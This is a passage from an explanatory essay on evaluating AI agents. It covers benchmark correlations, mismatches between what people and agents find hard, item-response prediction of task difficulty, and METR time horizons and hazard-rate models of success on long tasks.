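Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tasks, and r₁ₐ and r₂ₐ are each task's correlation with the average.

This procedure is meant to remove whatever general ability contributes to both scores. If 13 tasks had only one general ability in common, and every pair had a correlation of 0.66, each task would have a correlation of 0.79 with the average of eleven others. The partial correlation between two tasks would then be (0.66 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.08. A single general ability would therefore produce almost exactly the fall that Gabburo and colleagues found, so their result is not evidence against one.

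The partial correlation measures whether, among models with the same overall average, those that transcribe better also tend to translate better. On these tasks, being better at one barely predicts being better at another, unless the two are closely related, like two kinds of transcription. The average partial correlation was 0.38 for the seven pairs of tasks within the same family and 0.07 for the other 71 pairs.

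Some models also have very uneven scores. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model that specialises in reading text from images, came second at transcribing text, but 33 models had a better overall average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Gabburo and colleagues tested as a commercial comparison, came first at translation and 27th at transcribing pages with their headings and tables.

Part of the 0.66 correlation may come from answer style. A model from the Qwen family wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher on average than other models of the same size. Their advantage was 8.7 points on tasks scored by comparison with a reference answer, but only 2.7 points on the two tasks scored in other ways. A model that formats its answers as Qwen does can score higher on many tasks without understanding documents any better.

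### Choosing among the best models

Correlations also depend on which models are included. Suppose weak models average 30% on each of two benchmarks and an equal number of strong models average 70%. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on one benchmark is unrelated to its score on the other. The correlation across all the models is 0.94, but someone choosing among the strong models could not use their scores on one benchmark to predict their scores on the other.

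Real leaderboards mix weak and strong models. When Zhu grouped 409 configurations by their scores, 302 fell into a weaker and generally older group and 107 into a stronger, newer one. Zhu gives no separate correlations for the stronger group.

Gabburo and colleagues publish scores for two skills that an agent might need for invoices: picking out names and other details from a page, and answering questions about tables. The correlation between the two is 0.76 across all 45 models, but −0.55 among the eight models with an overall average of at least 65. The negative correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the group is small and seven of its models are from the Qwen family. Selecting models by their average also pushes correlations down, since a model that is poor at one task can reach the top group only by doing well at others. Still, the strong correlation across all the models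 doesn't help in choosing among these eight.

Rankings at the top can also depend on how ability is estimated. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard Kearns used, but on six benchmarks. They too found a strong general factor closely tied to size. They then estimated each model's general ability after allowing for its size, who had submitted it and how it had been trained. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

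Many of these models are modified copies of a few originals, so the ranking of the leading commercial models may be more stable. Hardy and colleagues also found signs that some training improves one skill but weakens another. After accounting for general ability, they found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on a test of that skill but tended to do worse on a test of informal reasoning. If companies tune their models for different purposes, two models of similar general ability could have quite different strengths.

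How an agent operates software may matter too. Artificial Analysis uses one harness for all its tests, so its scores can't show whether a ranking would change with a different interface. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) tested five models on the same tasks through three interfaces. Their benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. An agent might have to fill several customers' orders on time at the lowest cost. It sent commands from code, used a web browser's text description of each page, or looked at screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Rana and Ivanov used the same automatic check of the final records for all three interfaces.

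Across the 12 combinations of model and interface, agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of runs and also found the best solution in 17.4%. With screenshots, the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) earned no points in more than 500 runs, and Rana and Ivanov stopped those tests early. An agent that works through code doesn't need to find the right button in a screenshot, so the manager should be cautious about using a ranking of coding agents to choose one that will click through her accounting software.

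### What a perfect correlation leaves open

Suppose that three agents score 40%, 60% and 80% on a set of coding tasks, and 30%, 50% and 70% on 100 bookkeeping tasks. The correlation is 1, as in the earlier example of coding and legal tasks. The manager can again use it to choose an agent, but not to predict whether that agent will succeed or which tasks it will fail.

The third agent is the best on the market, but it will still fail 30 of the bookkeeping tasks, and she cannot tell from the correlation which 30. It might solve everything that the weaker agents solve and fail only the 30 hardest tasks. Or it might fail exactly the 30 tasks that the weakest agent solves, which is possible because it only needs to solve the other 70. The six scores are the same in both cases. In the first case, she could give the hardest tasks to a person, as long as she can recognise which tasks are hard for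 an agent.

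## Do agents find hard what people find hard?

If the manager knew which bookkeeping tasks are hard for an agent, she could keep those for a person. Her own sense of difficulty helps somewhat, because among tasks of the same kind, those that take people longest are often harder for agents too. It is a much worse guide across different kinds of work, where an agent may struggle with something a person does without thinking.

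### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues call the way people generalise from a model's answers the *human generalization function*. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′. A model fits the function well if people who have seen a few of its answers can tell which other questions it will get right. The hypothetical model that can do multivariable but not single-variable calculus fits badly, because people who see it solve a hard problem will trust it with an easier one.

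Most random pairs of questions in the survey left people's estimates unchanged, so after each stage the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs that would change them. On a final test of 492 pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the previous answer was right. Among random pairs, BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

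People made some inferences that were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model could tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man in the heart or one who took away his son's games as a punishment, but it got that question wrong. The model also worked out which position one football player held after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question about another player.

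Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their real answers matched the beliefs BERT predicted people would have. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). For a user who requires 99%, it had the worst (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best (0.392). They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

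The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The gap at 99% is small and comes from 500 pairs of questions, so it could be due to chance. At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. A model that fails 20% of questions would score about the same as one that fails 60% if people doubted both equally on those questions, although the second would mislead them three times as often. The most capable model in the test, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. There seems to be no published repeat on later models, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's habits to change as they learn what models can do. The survey is good evidence that people generalise in a regular way that can mislead them, but it doesn't show how often this misleads them about today's agents.

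### Jaggedness and its possible causes

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment in which management consultants did realistic work with or without GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 did better on tasks that suited it, but they were more likely to get the answer wrong on a task the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier".

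*Jaggedness* now refers more generally to strengths and weaknesses that don't match how hard people expect tasks to be. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick asks how AI can be superhuman at diagnosing illnesses from a list of symptoms, yet bad at simple visual puzzles or at running a vending machine. Such examples go out of date quickly. He notes that hard mathematics was a famous weakness until shortly before he wrote.

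A common explanation is that companies can train models more effectively where a computer can check the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This is easy for a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, but hard for a tactful letter to a supplier. If this explanation is right, agents should do well wherever answers are easy to check, even if people find the work hard. The rapid improvement in mathematics and coding fits this prediction, but the evidence is circumstantial, because companies had other reasons to concentrate on those subjects, such as demand from programmers. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks with checkable answers, so weaknesses elsewhere are harder to measure. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without automatic checking and compare the two versions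 on tasks that people find equally hard.

One of two other causes Mollick emphasises is that models don't permanently remember what they learn on the job. He cites an attempt to map AI's abilities that found rapid gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning, but very little improvement in memory. A task can therefore be easy for an employee who has done it before but hard for an agent that has to learn it anew each time.

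The other cause is which weaknesses companies choose to fix. Models could already condense a book into an outline for a presentation, but their slides were dull because the models had to build them with code. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and the slides suddenly improved. This is a single example, but it shows how fixing one weakness can make a whole group of tasks easier at once, whereas no person's skills would improve that way overnight.

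Memorised text can also make a hard question easy for a model. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares how agents and people search collections of documents. In one test, six leading models answered questions without access to the documents and got 11% right on average. The paper attributes about 3 percentage points of this to lucky guesses and the other 8 to public documents in the models' training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same problem in research that uses language models to simulate people. If a model answers like a person only because the test was in its training data, it may not answer related questions as a person would.

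### Tasks that take people minutes

Some tasks are hard for agents because of how they see and operate a computer. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, contains 108 long tasks on a simulated desktop. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and an email that arrives while it is working. Two people timed each task, and the researchers counted it as easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes and hard if more than two hours. They counted a task as easy for agents if five models' average score, with partial credit for completed steps, was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

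Of the tasks that people found hard, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the tasks people found moderately difficult and 44.4% of those they found easy. The researchers conclude that difficulty for people and difficulty for agents broadly match, except on the tasks people found easy, only 11.1% of which were also easy for agents.

That last figure probably comes from a single task. The percentages fit groups of 38 hard, 61 medium and 9 easy tasks (108 in total), and one in nine is 11.1%. Even the best agent in the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 54.8%, so few tasks of any length could meet the threshold for being easy for agents. The result is therefore better evidence that agents did poorly overall than that they ranked the tasks differently from people. The tasks that people finish quickly were less often hard for these agents than the long ones, though hardly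 any were easy.

The individual failures are more informative than the percentages. They can occur in jobs that a manager would have no reason to think difficult. In one task, an advertisement keeps moving around a travel website while the user tries to book. A person closes it easily. The agent correctly works out from a screenshot where the close button is, but the screenshot is a few seconds old and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. People also check an edited video by watching it, while an agent might look at only a handful of still frames.

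Two agents can also find different things hard. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that required visual precision (51.2 against 43.9), such as rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. Opus 4.7 scored higher on tasks that required stopping to ask the user something (52.0 against 43.1), though there were only six of these. If the manager changes agents, she may have to learn the new agent's weak points.

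### How agreement can reverse

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared people and models on 100 short puzzles, 20 from each of five families. Solvers had to make 24 from four numbers, find a shortest path through a maze, place rooks on a board so that none attacked another, or fill in one cell of a sudoku or Minesweeper grid. Each puzzle had several correct answers and was simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by effort. They used the median time people took to reach a correct answer and the median number of tokens each model wrote while reasoning. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

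Within a family of puzzles, the ones that took people longest also tended to need the most reasoning from the models. The average correlation between people and a model ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as between two models. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models was negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32.

Six invented puzzles show how both results can be true.

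| Puzzle | Seconds for a person | Reasoning tokens for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic A | 60 | 100 |
| Arithmetic B | 70 | 200 |
| Arithmetic C | 80 | 300 |
| Maze A | 10 | 600 |
| Maze B | 20 | 700 |
| Maze C | 30 | 800 |

Within each family, the puzzles have the same order of difficulty for the person and the model, and the correlation is 1. But arithmetic is slow for the person and quick for the model, while mazes are the reverse. The correlation across all six puzzles is −0.81 because this difference between the families outweighs the agreement within them. The real data had the same pattern. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people.

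If work is like these puzzles, the manager can trust her judgment that a forty-line invoice is harder for the agent than a four-line one, but not her judgment that it is harder than a two-line email.

Each correlation rests on only 20 puzzles, so they vary widely, from 0.15 between people and Gemini on arithmetic to 0.86 for the same pair on the rook puzzles. Time and tokens are also different measures, and neither counts failures. Still, time seems to be a reasonable sign of difficulty for people. In the document search, they answered 86% of questions correctly when they took less than a minute and 68% when they took more than ten.

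### Children's tests give a different pattern

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *LEVANTE-bench*. They gave models that can read images six kinds of test: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, visual patterns, what other people believe and feel, and recognising rotated shapes. Children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, 1,547 in all, had taken the same kinds of test. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than acting as agents.

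In this comparison, the kinds of test that were harder for children were generally harder for models too, and the match was closest for the larger and more accurate models. Within a test, how easy a question was for children usually had a small positive correlation with whether models got it right. Compared with the models, children did relatively well at addition and badly at fractions. Children were better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the models were better at rotating solid ones.

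The weak agreement within tests is partly a statistical effect. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question right, which leaves no differences in difficulty to compare. All the models scored close to chance on the rotation test, so their results were mostly noise. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring effort, which varies even when every answer is right.

The disagreement about whole kinds of task probably depends on which kinds the researchers included. With only five or six kinds, one or two can decide the result. Arithmetic and mazes largely caused the reversal in the puzzles. Tan and colleagues trace most of the remaining gap between children and models to vocabulary, which the models did very well, and rotation, which they could barely do. Neither study sampled the work of an accounts department, so the manager can't assume that her sense of which jobs are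 hard will be right, or that it will be backwards.

Tan and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that models and children chose. In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about other people's minds, the smallest models' wrong answers were most like those of less able children, and larger models' were more like those of more able children. On the vocabulary and pattern tests, the similarity depended more on the particular model. Some model errors therefore resemble those of people who are still learning.

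### The same score with different failures

The document search is closer to office work than puzzles or children's tests are. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people and agents used the same search engine to answer 500 questions from a collection of 800 PDF files, including financial reports, government forms and legal papers. A question might require adding up a total from two annual reports. People and Gemini 3 Pro, the best agent, both got about 82% right.

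The people and Gemini often failed on different questions. There were 54 questions that only the people answered correctly and 53 that only Gemini did. The researchers measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two solvers always succeed and fail together, and 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.24 between the people and Gemini, and about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy.

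People and Gemini found some of the same questions hard, though the overlap was smaller than between two agents. The researchers' figures imply that people and Gemini shared about 360 successes and about 33 failures across the 500 questions. Gemini failed nearly 40% of the questions that people failed, roughly twice what one would expect if their failures were unrelated. The researchers' statement that people and agents succeed on "largely different questions" is therefore too strong.

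A kappa of 1 is also an unrealistic standard, because repeated runs of the same agent can have different outcomes. When Rabanser and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 repeatedly on GAIA, about 25% of pairs of runs had different outcomes, giving a kappa of about 0.46. Two models with a kappa of 0.43 may therefore agree almost as much as two runs of the same model, though the two figures come from different tests.

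People and Gemini also failed for different reasons. In 64% of the cases where only the people failed, they had found the right page but misread it, which the researchers attributed to tiredness. Of Gemini's failures, 43% were misreadings and another 43% were searches that never reached the right document. People usually knew what to look for and answered about half the questions after a single search. Gemini answered only 12% that way, but caught up by running many more searches.

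Some of what made a question hard for agents would be difficult to spot by reading the question. Their accuracy did not depend on how many pages separated two pieces of evidence, but it fell by 38 percentage points when the pieces came from passages about dissimilar things. An agent is therefore likely to have more trouble connecting a menu to a budget than connecting similar passages far apart in a long report, which a manager might not expect.

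People and agents can usefully check each other when they fail on different tasks. The people and Gemini together would have scored about 93% if someone could always tell which of their two answers was right. Two agents with the same accuracy would gain less from checking each other, because they fail on the same tasks more often.

### Are the errors random?

The agreement between models is evidence against Schneier and Sanders's claim that language models make errors at seemingly random times and evenly across subjects. Random errors would fall on different tasks for each model. In the puzzles, the correlation between two models' difficulty scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across all five families. However, these scores measured effort, and the models answered almost every puzzle correctly.

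A stronger test comes from coding, where public leaderboards record which agent solved which task. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of agents left out of their data. Their simplest method used only the share of other agents that had solved each task. It ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, and 84% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If errors fell on tasks at random, the figure would be 50%.

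Errors that look random to a user can therefore follow an order of difficulty that the user can't see. Some errors are still random, since repeated runs of the same task can end differently. Agents' order of difficulty also overlaps with people's, particularly in software. According to Ge and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Still, a manager who judges tasks only by how hard people find them will see failures that seem to have no pattern.

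### Can anyone learn the agents' order of difficulty?

Ge and colleagues use a method that examiners developed for school tests. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, every agent has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty β. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. That chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The model ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty that is the same for every agent, and a better agent has a higher chance of success on every task.

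Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each task by fitting the model to agents' past results. They then look for task features that predict difficulty, so that they can estimate it for tasks no agent has tried. In one method, a language model grades each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to check. The grader has access to the written request, the surrounding code, the tests that the agent's work must pass and an expert's solution.

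The table shows how well this works on new tasks from a benchmark that agents have partly completed. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The predictions in the first row use only the agent's average success rate. The last row is a ceiling, because Ge and colleagues fitted that version to all the results, including those it had to predict.

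| What the prediction uses | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The agent's ability and the written request | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The agent's ability and all the task's materials | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The high ceiling suggests that a single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits coding agents quite well. Much of that ranking is hard to predict in advance, though, since even the full materials leave a gap of 0.10 to 0.17. The second row is the most relevant to the manager, who has the request but no expert's solution. On three benchmarks, predicting from the request alone is a little better than using the agent's average. It is no better on GSO, which asks agents to make programs run faster.

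Predictions become less accurate when the kind of task changes. Ge and colleagues trained their method on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth. Predictions based on the grader's features scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. Those based on the model's average success rate scored 0.57 and 0.64, and the ceiling was about 0.91. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. All four benchmarks involve programming, so a method trained on them would probably do even worse on invoice tasks.

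Performance is easier to predict for a new agent than for a new task. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and another for its harness. This method scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the ceiling, for combinations they had left out but whose model and harness both appeared elsewhere in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, its first estimate of a new agent's ability was as accurate as testing the agent on about ten random tasks. They warn that adding the two numbers may stop working as companies train models for particular harnesses. The method also can't estimate the ability of an agent built on a completely new model, which is often what a buyer is considering.

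### What a buyer can do about it

An organisation's mix of tasks differs from a benchmark's. In the model presented in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an agent does worse for an organisation than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation uses it most for the tasks it handles worst.

Suppose a benchmark is half invoices and half letters, and an agent fails 5% of the invoices and 25% of the letters. Its published failure rate is 15%. But it will fail 7% of the time in a department where 90% of the work is invoices and the rest is letters, and 23% of the time where those proportions are reversed. Each department could have calculated its own figure if it had known the agent's separate failure rates for invoices and letters and its own mix of work.

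Gans therefore argues that providers should report results for each category of task, so that buyers can reweight them. He applies the same reasoning to when an organisation should start using an agent, whether it should study its own workload first, which faults it should pay to fix, and when it should check the agent's output. His model is theoretical, so it can't show how large the gap usually is. But the puzzle results suggest that separate figures would be most useful for comparing one kind of work with another, where people's intuition is worst.

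Categories only help if the tasks within them are about equally hard for the agent. "Invoices" might include both typed files, which an agent reads easily, and photographs of crumpled receipts, which are harder for it. Reports by category also can't cover a supplier's odd form or a firm's own rules. The manager would still have to try the agent on a sample of each kind of work she plans to give it, including the kinds that seem too easy to need a test. The sample doesn't have to be huge. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of failing each task of a given kind, it has only about a 4% chance of completing 30 without a failure.

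## Does success on short tasks carry over to long ones?

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the decline starts early. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half the tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, but it failed about one in five of those that take little more than an hour. A sample of single invoices therefore won't show the manager whether an agent can close the month's accounts, a job that takes her accountant two days.

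### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about an hour requires working out the rules for converting data from one format to another and writing a program to do the conversion. The longest takes 30 hours.

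METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

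chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the task's length, T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. The curve is logistic, like the Rasch model's, but uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If T₅₀ is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half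 the time, then after one success it would succeed again on the same task about 83% of the time, but its chance on a different task of the same length would still be about 50%.

METR also distinguishes a long task from many short ones. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Processing 300 unrelated invoices is likewise a short task repeated, but closing the accounts is a long task because each correction can change the next steps.

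Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, says they grew about sixfold over the next nine months. Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in early 2026. When METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

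### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. In statistics, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the *hazard*. If the hazard is constant, success decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time:

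chance of success = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an 80% chance of finishing one day's work has a 64% chance of finishing two days' work. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps, each with the same small risk of failure, and one failed step ruined the whole task. Ord therefore took this model's good fit to METR's data as a sign that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

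The formula also predicts how much shorter than T₅₀ a task must be for an agent to do it reliably. For 80% success, 2^(−t / T₅₀) = 0.8, so t / T₅₀ = −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32. For 99% success, t / T₅₀ = −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145, or about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

The predicted 80% horizon was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, but it is far too long for Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

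| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's curve | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

If Opus 4.6 had a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, it would fail 7% of tasks that are 1 hour 10 minutes long. On METR's curve, it fails three times as often.

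### Why moderate tasks go wrong so often

The gap could arise even if the hazard were constant within every task, as long as some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 44 minutes, because it already fails many of the risky ones. The rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take 4 hours 54 minutes, because the agent still completes nearly all the safe ones. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.15, instead of the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same constant hazard.

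GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks show that tasks of equal length do differ this much. So does a finding from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which reports the finding, all of an agent's runs at a task in METR's data ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Nguyen and Fithian consider human time a good guide to difficulty overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

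The shape of METR's curve also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. It implies that an agent with a long horizon will almost never fail a very easy task, but agents sometimes do. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

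Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise changes Opus 4.6's horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.17. Although METR is very unsure of it, the correction suggests that a good part of the apparent gap comes from measurement error.

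The 80% horizon also depends on whether it describes a typical task or one picked at random. Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and according to Zhao, Jonas Moss found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that accounting for this separates the two meanings and moves the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The manager needs the figure for a random task because she can't know beforehand whether her next job is typical.

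### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

If agents settled into a task, the first hour would be the most dangerous, and one that had got through it could be left alone. Hamilton (2026) tested METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is smaller, and rises when k is larger. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. These results persuaded Ord to abandon his earlier view. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he gives 0.6 as the usual value for agents.

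The table shows what each value implies for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

An agent with a lower k therefore succeeds more often on very long tasks but less often on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach. With a 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, an agent would achieve 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than about 40 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant hazard. But the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, and Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR says that measuring this horizon would require about 300 highly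 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

Zhao argues that Hamilton's values don't show that the hazard falls within a task, because nobody observed the same task at several lengths. METR's data come from different tasks, and a mixture of safe and risky tasks can produce a k below 1 even when each task's hazard is constant. Ord had given the same warning in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that this explanation is possible whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it does for both models in the earlier table.

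Comparing repeated short runs with single long ones is a better test. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to include a failure as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the pair of short runs should be more likely to include a failure, because the agent goes through the riskier first hour twice. When Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested that the hazard rose. In the newer data, that pattern disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

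The comparison assumes that long and short tasks include the same mix of safe and risky ones, and that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the hazard will seem to rise even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. So there is no good evidence that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has been working for a while.

### How people do on long tasks

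People's success also falls with length, but more slowly. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. If their hazard rate were constant, they would complete about 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they actually completed more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's first paper gives the constant-hazard prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, which is the figure for six.)

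Ord and Hamilton both suggest that people may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes partway through a task. An accountant whose totals don't match at the end of the first day can find the error, fix it and continue. The human curve is only indirect evidence of this. It combines people of different ability, and the more able people would account for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks even if nobody corrected a mistake.

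METR also considers the human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low, since it paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. Some lacked the right expertise. Others guessed or gave up early because they could earn more by moving on to another task, which an accountant who has to finish the month's accounts can't do. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded.

Failed runs give more direct evidence about recovery, though only for old models. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, a 2024 model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Giving up too early was o1's most common problem, accounting for 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons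 have grown.

An agent could also make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, an effect known as self-conditioning. The record of its work stays in the model's input, so a wrong total in step three may influence every later step. To separate this effect from task difficulty, researchers could insert an error into the record and compare the agent's next steps with those in a run without the inserted error. Zhao recommends such experiments on tasks cut off at several lengths, and cites *The illusion of diminishing returns* by Sinha and colleagues among the controlled studies that address the question more directly than time horizons can.

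The manager can limit the damage in either case by dividing the work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of closing the accounts correctly, and the job consists of ten equally risky stages that must all be right. Each stage then has a 93% chance of success. If she checks and corrects the agent's work after every stage, she should expect to find an error in about one stage in fifteen, instead of finding half the time that the finished accounts are wrong. This works only if she can recognise an error and if checking takes much less time than doing the work.

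### Horizons in other kinds of work

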